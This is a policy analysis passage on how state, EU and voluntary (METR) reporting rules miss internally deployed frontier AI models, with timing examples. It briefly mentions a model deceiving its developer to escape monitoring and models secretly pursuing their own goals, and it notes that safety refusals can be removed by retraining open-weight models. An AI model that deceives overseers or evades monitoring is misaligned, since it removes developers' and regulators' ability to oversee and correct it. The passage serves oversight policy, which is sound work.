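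| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

In the three states, only companies with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must send the quarterly summaries. All three states keep the summaries confidential and exempt them from public records requests. The public gets a report when the company "deploys" a model, which the laws define as making it available to a third party for anything other than developing or evaluating it.

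The compute thresholds would have missed some of the models that surprised people. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was below the American threshold and DeepSeek's R1 was below even the European one, although Grok 4 was well above both.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies further gaps in the California and New York laws. A company must review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word. The regulator receives summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent way to check them. The company also decides which changes to a model are big enough to require a new public report. In the paper's example, a company assesses a model in January and then retrains it a little every day. By March the model may be much more capable, although no single change seemed worth reporting.

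The summaries also cover catastrophic risk from internal use, which is slightly different from what officials would ask about. A company that trusts its employees and guards the model well could truthfully report that this risk is low, even if the model is extraordinarily good at hacking. An official who wants to know what attackers will have in six months needs to know how well the model can hack.

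Even a useful summary might not reach the people who could act on it. California's law lets the state pass safety incident reports and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the quarterly summaries, and neither does Illinois's. New York's law expressly lets the office send the summaries to other government bodies and consider additional reporting requirements, so New York could fix some of these gaps without a new law.

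The European rules are broader on paper but less certain. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, considers it an open question whether the act covers internal use at all. The act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", but for general-purpose models it refers only to placing them on the market. Kwon and Casper point to a recital under which a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. They think this would cover most internal models, because employees use them with tools and connections to company systems.

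Kwon and Casper nevertheless expect the AI Office to receive little about such models beyond the general description of safety procedures, because the Code requires a full report only when a company places a model on the market. If the recital's meaning of "on the market" also applies to the Code, companies would owe the full report as soon as they began using a model internally, but nobody has tested this yet.

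Where the Code does apply, it asks for information that the American laws don't. With each full report, the company has to include:

- what methods it plans to use to develop the model over the next six months, including the use of other AI models, and how more advanced versions may differ in ability;
- any new design that makes computing substantially more efficient;
- any scaling law that suggests a new way to improve models.

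In its general description, the company must also estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk category than any it has now. It may give a range of dates or probabilities, with its assumptions.

This is close to what strategic warning needs. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the same month Anthropic's employees began using Mythos Preview. A report on Opus 4.6 that followed the Code would have given the AI Office at least a general idea of what was coming. If the Code had existed in September 2024, OpenAI's report on o1 should have described reasoning training as a new way to improve models, four months before R1. But a company could satisfy the Code's wording with a "high-level" description so vague that officials would learn little from it.

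### Six weeks inside a company

Suppose a company with over $500 million in revenue trains a model with 2×10²⁶ FLOP. Its employees start using it on day 0, nothing goes wrong, and the company releases it on day 42. If all the rules were in force, and the EU counted only the release as placing the model on the market, the reports would arrive as follows:

| Recipient | What it receives | When |
|---|---|---|
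| The three states | Confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | The next quarterly date, which could be any day up to day 91 |
| EU AI Office | Full report on the model | Day 42, or up to three weeks later if the office accepts a shorter interim report |
| The public | Report with summaries of the risk assessments | Day 42 |

Since a quarter has about 91 days, the chance that a quarterly date falls within the six weeks is

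42 / 91 ≈ 46%.

So the states would more often than not hear nothing before the release. When they did hear something, they would have three weeks' notice on average. A company can also propose another "reasonable" schedule. New York and Illinois must approve the change, but in California the company only has to notify the state in writing. With a report every six months, the chance that a state hears anything before the release would fall to 23%.

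Anthropic also had Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it. A company that reported at the end of each calendar quarter would have sent California its summary on March 31, a week before the announcement and five days after the leak revealed the model.

The state laws' rules on incidents wouldn't have helped either, because discovering that a model can break into Firefox doesn't count as a "critical safety incident". Most such incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe.

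### Reporting when internal use begins

The simplest remedy would be to time the report to the start of internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, proposes a version of this. A company would write a system card describing the model's abilities, test results and safety measures before its employees start using the model. It would share the card with cleared employees and relevant government agencies instead of publishing it.

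Stix and colleagues also recommend that companies and governments write emergency plans together. These plans matter for warning because an agency that receives an alarming system card needs to know how to respond. Their other recommendations concern safety inside the company: testing whether a model secretly pursues its own goals, limiting who can use it, and setting up a board to oversee internal use.

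They address all this to companies and suggest that governments could offer something in return, such as access to energy or better security. These incentives might persuade a company that would otherwise keep quiet, but they also let it bargain over what it reveals. Other dangerous industries have less choice about what they disclose. Kwon and Casper note that the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors inside power plants, and that drug companies submit trial plans before testing begins.

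IAPS has a more modest proposal that companies could adopt under existing law. Maheshwari and colleagues designed one standard report on internal use that would serve California, New York and the EU. A company would write a new report whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing that this use was safe. It could usually limit the report to its most capable or riskiest internal model and send sensitive details, such as signs that employees might misuse the model, only to regulators.

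In the six-week example, the document would be ready on day 0 under either proposal. If the company also sent it to officials that day, they would have the full 42 days, which is plenty of time to warn the maintainers of important software. The IAPS report would focus on whether internal use is safe, so Apollo's system card would probably be more useful to someone preparing for the release.

### METR's terms of access

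METR tried looking inside AI companies without relying on new laws. *METR's Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Each also shared private information about the models' abilities, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing.

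METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its confidential information METR could publish. METR then wrote a report on the whole industry. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to block it. METR considers this an improvement over earlier arrangements.

METR assessed each company over a period of time instead of waiting for a release, which suits the problem of internal models much better than testing one product does. Anthropic's employees started using Mythos Preview eight days into the period, so an evaluator with this access could in principle have seen the model well before the public did. But the next exercise, listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, didn't start until August. A company could have adopted a model in April and released it in July, between the two exercises.

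Participation was voluntary, and a company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information. Readers wouldn't know if a fifth company had joined and then left. Companies could also redact or anonymize whatever they had supplied, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to the assessment, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

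METR openly says this is because it depends on good relations with the companies. A reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That seems right, and a legal duty to admit an evaluator would change it. From 2028, Illinois will impose a similar duty, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and show it all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what they publish.

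However, the Illinois auditor will check whether the company has followed the law and its own safety procedures, not how good its models are. The auditor could confirm that the company tested a model properly without revealing that the model was seven months ahead of the trend. METR's voluntary exercise therefore gives outsiders more of the information they lack, although it is easier to refuse than the Illinois audit.

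### What disclosure could cost

Disclosure may help rivals even if it reveals no methods, because learning that something is possible can be enough to make them try harder. If a company published its internal scores on day 0 instead of day 42, its rivals would learn of a breakthrough six weeks sooner, which is a real drawback if the breakthrough is in a dangerous skill. A confidential report to a government avoids this problem unless it leaks. Rivals would learn almost nothing new from a public score for a model on the usual trend.

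Methods are more sensitive, and the EU code asks for summaries of the kind of improvement that companies most want to hide. The AI Office has to keep them confidential, but every additional office that holds such files gives spies another target. Illinois addresses this risk by letting companies require auditors to read documents on company premises and limit the notes they take, but the state itself receives only a redacted version of the audit. For early warning, officials need to know roughly how much compute a new method saves and whether others could copy it cheaply. They rarely need the details of how it works.

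Companies and their trade groups also object to the burden. Several groups, including TechNet, opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Lawmakers did loosen the bill, perhaps partly in response. An earlier draft required annual outside audits from 2030, according to another Assembly analysis, but the final law requires none. Lawmakers also removed risk assessments for internal models from the public reports and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

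The remaining burden looks small. METR's later project at Anthropic took roughly half a year of one person's work, plus the time of the employees METR interviewed. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford that, and smaller companies don't have to send the summaries. The $1 million fine is also small, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the summary rule covers, so a company that wanted to hide a model might risk it.

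Government reactions to disclosure could be a more serious problem. A company that fears an order like the one that shut off Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 has a reason to describe its next model as blandly as possible. Governments would probably get franker reports if they said in advance what actions a report could lead to, starting with a meeting and further tests.

The worry about false assurance is harder to answer. An official who receives a reassuring summary every three months may stop looking for other evidence, even though nobody has checked the summary. The state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they make an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and an honest company can still misjudge its own model. It would help if each summary came with the test results and a list of what the company had not tested.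 Regulators should also keep checking the summaries against other indicators and ask the company questions when the two don't match.

A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model parameters. Kwon and Casper point out that this power would be of little use against a company the department didn't know about. New York will require large developers to register, which will tell the state who they are but not which models they have.

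### Developers who don't report

These duties do little about developers abroad. California's definition of a developer isn't limited to American companies, but the state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets there. Many of the relevant models also use too little training compute to be covered. DeepSeek-V3's training compute was about a thirtieth of the threshold in the American laws and about a third of the European one.

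Governments don't need the developer's cooperation to test an open-weight model. They can download it on the day it comes out, run it on their own computers and test it for as long as they like. They can also retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, as an attacker would. The UK's AISI and the US government's CAISI have both tested Chinese open-weight models this way, and their results gave officials a much better idea of the models' hacking ability than the developers' announcements did.

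Such tests are cheap by government standards. At the $2.19 per million tokens that DeepSeek charged for R1's output, one attempt at one of AISI's simulated attacks, using the full budget of 100 million tokens, would cost at most $219, and a hundred attempts about $22,000. The larger expense is the staff who design and maintain the tests.

The speed of an evaluation matters more than its cost. METR published its evaluation of DeepSeek-V3 about seven weeks after the model came out and its evaluation of R1 after 44 days, both without DeepSeek's involvement. It evaluated GPT-5 with OpenAI's cooperation and published the results on the day of the release. A government team with its tests and computers ready could do the most urgent checks on a new open-weight model within days. The developer can't take the model back by then, but the results can still help defenders decide what to fix first.

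Testers can sometimes start earlier, on a preview, as they could have done with R1-Lite-Preview two months before R1. They can't test models that a foreign company keeps entirely to itself, so officials have to rely on intelligence work and indirect evidence such as chips and publications.

Reports from American companies would also give some warning about foreign models. Open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind in hacking. If officials learned of a new hacking ability on the first day an American company had it, six weeks before release, they would have about five and a half to eight and a half months before anyone could download a model that matched it. But if a Chinese company found the next method first, American reports would give no warning, and officials might learn of the new ability only when they tested the model.
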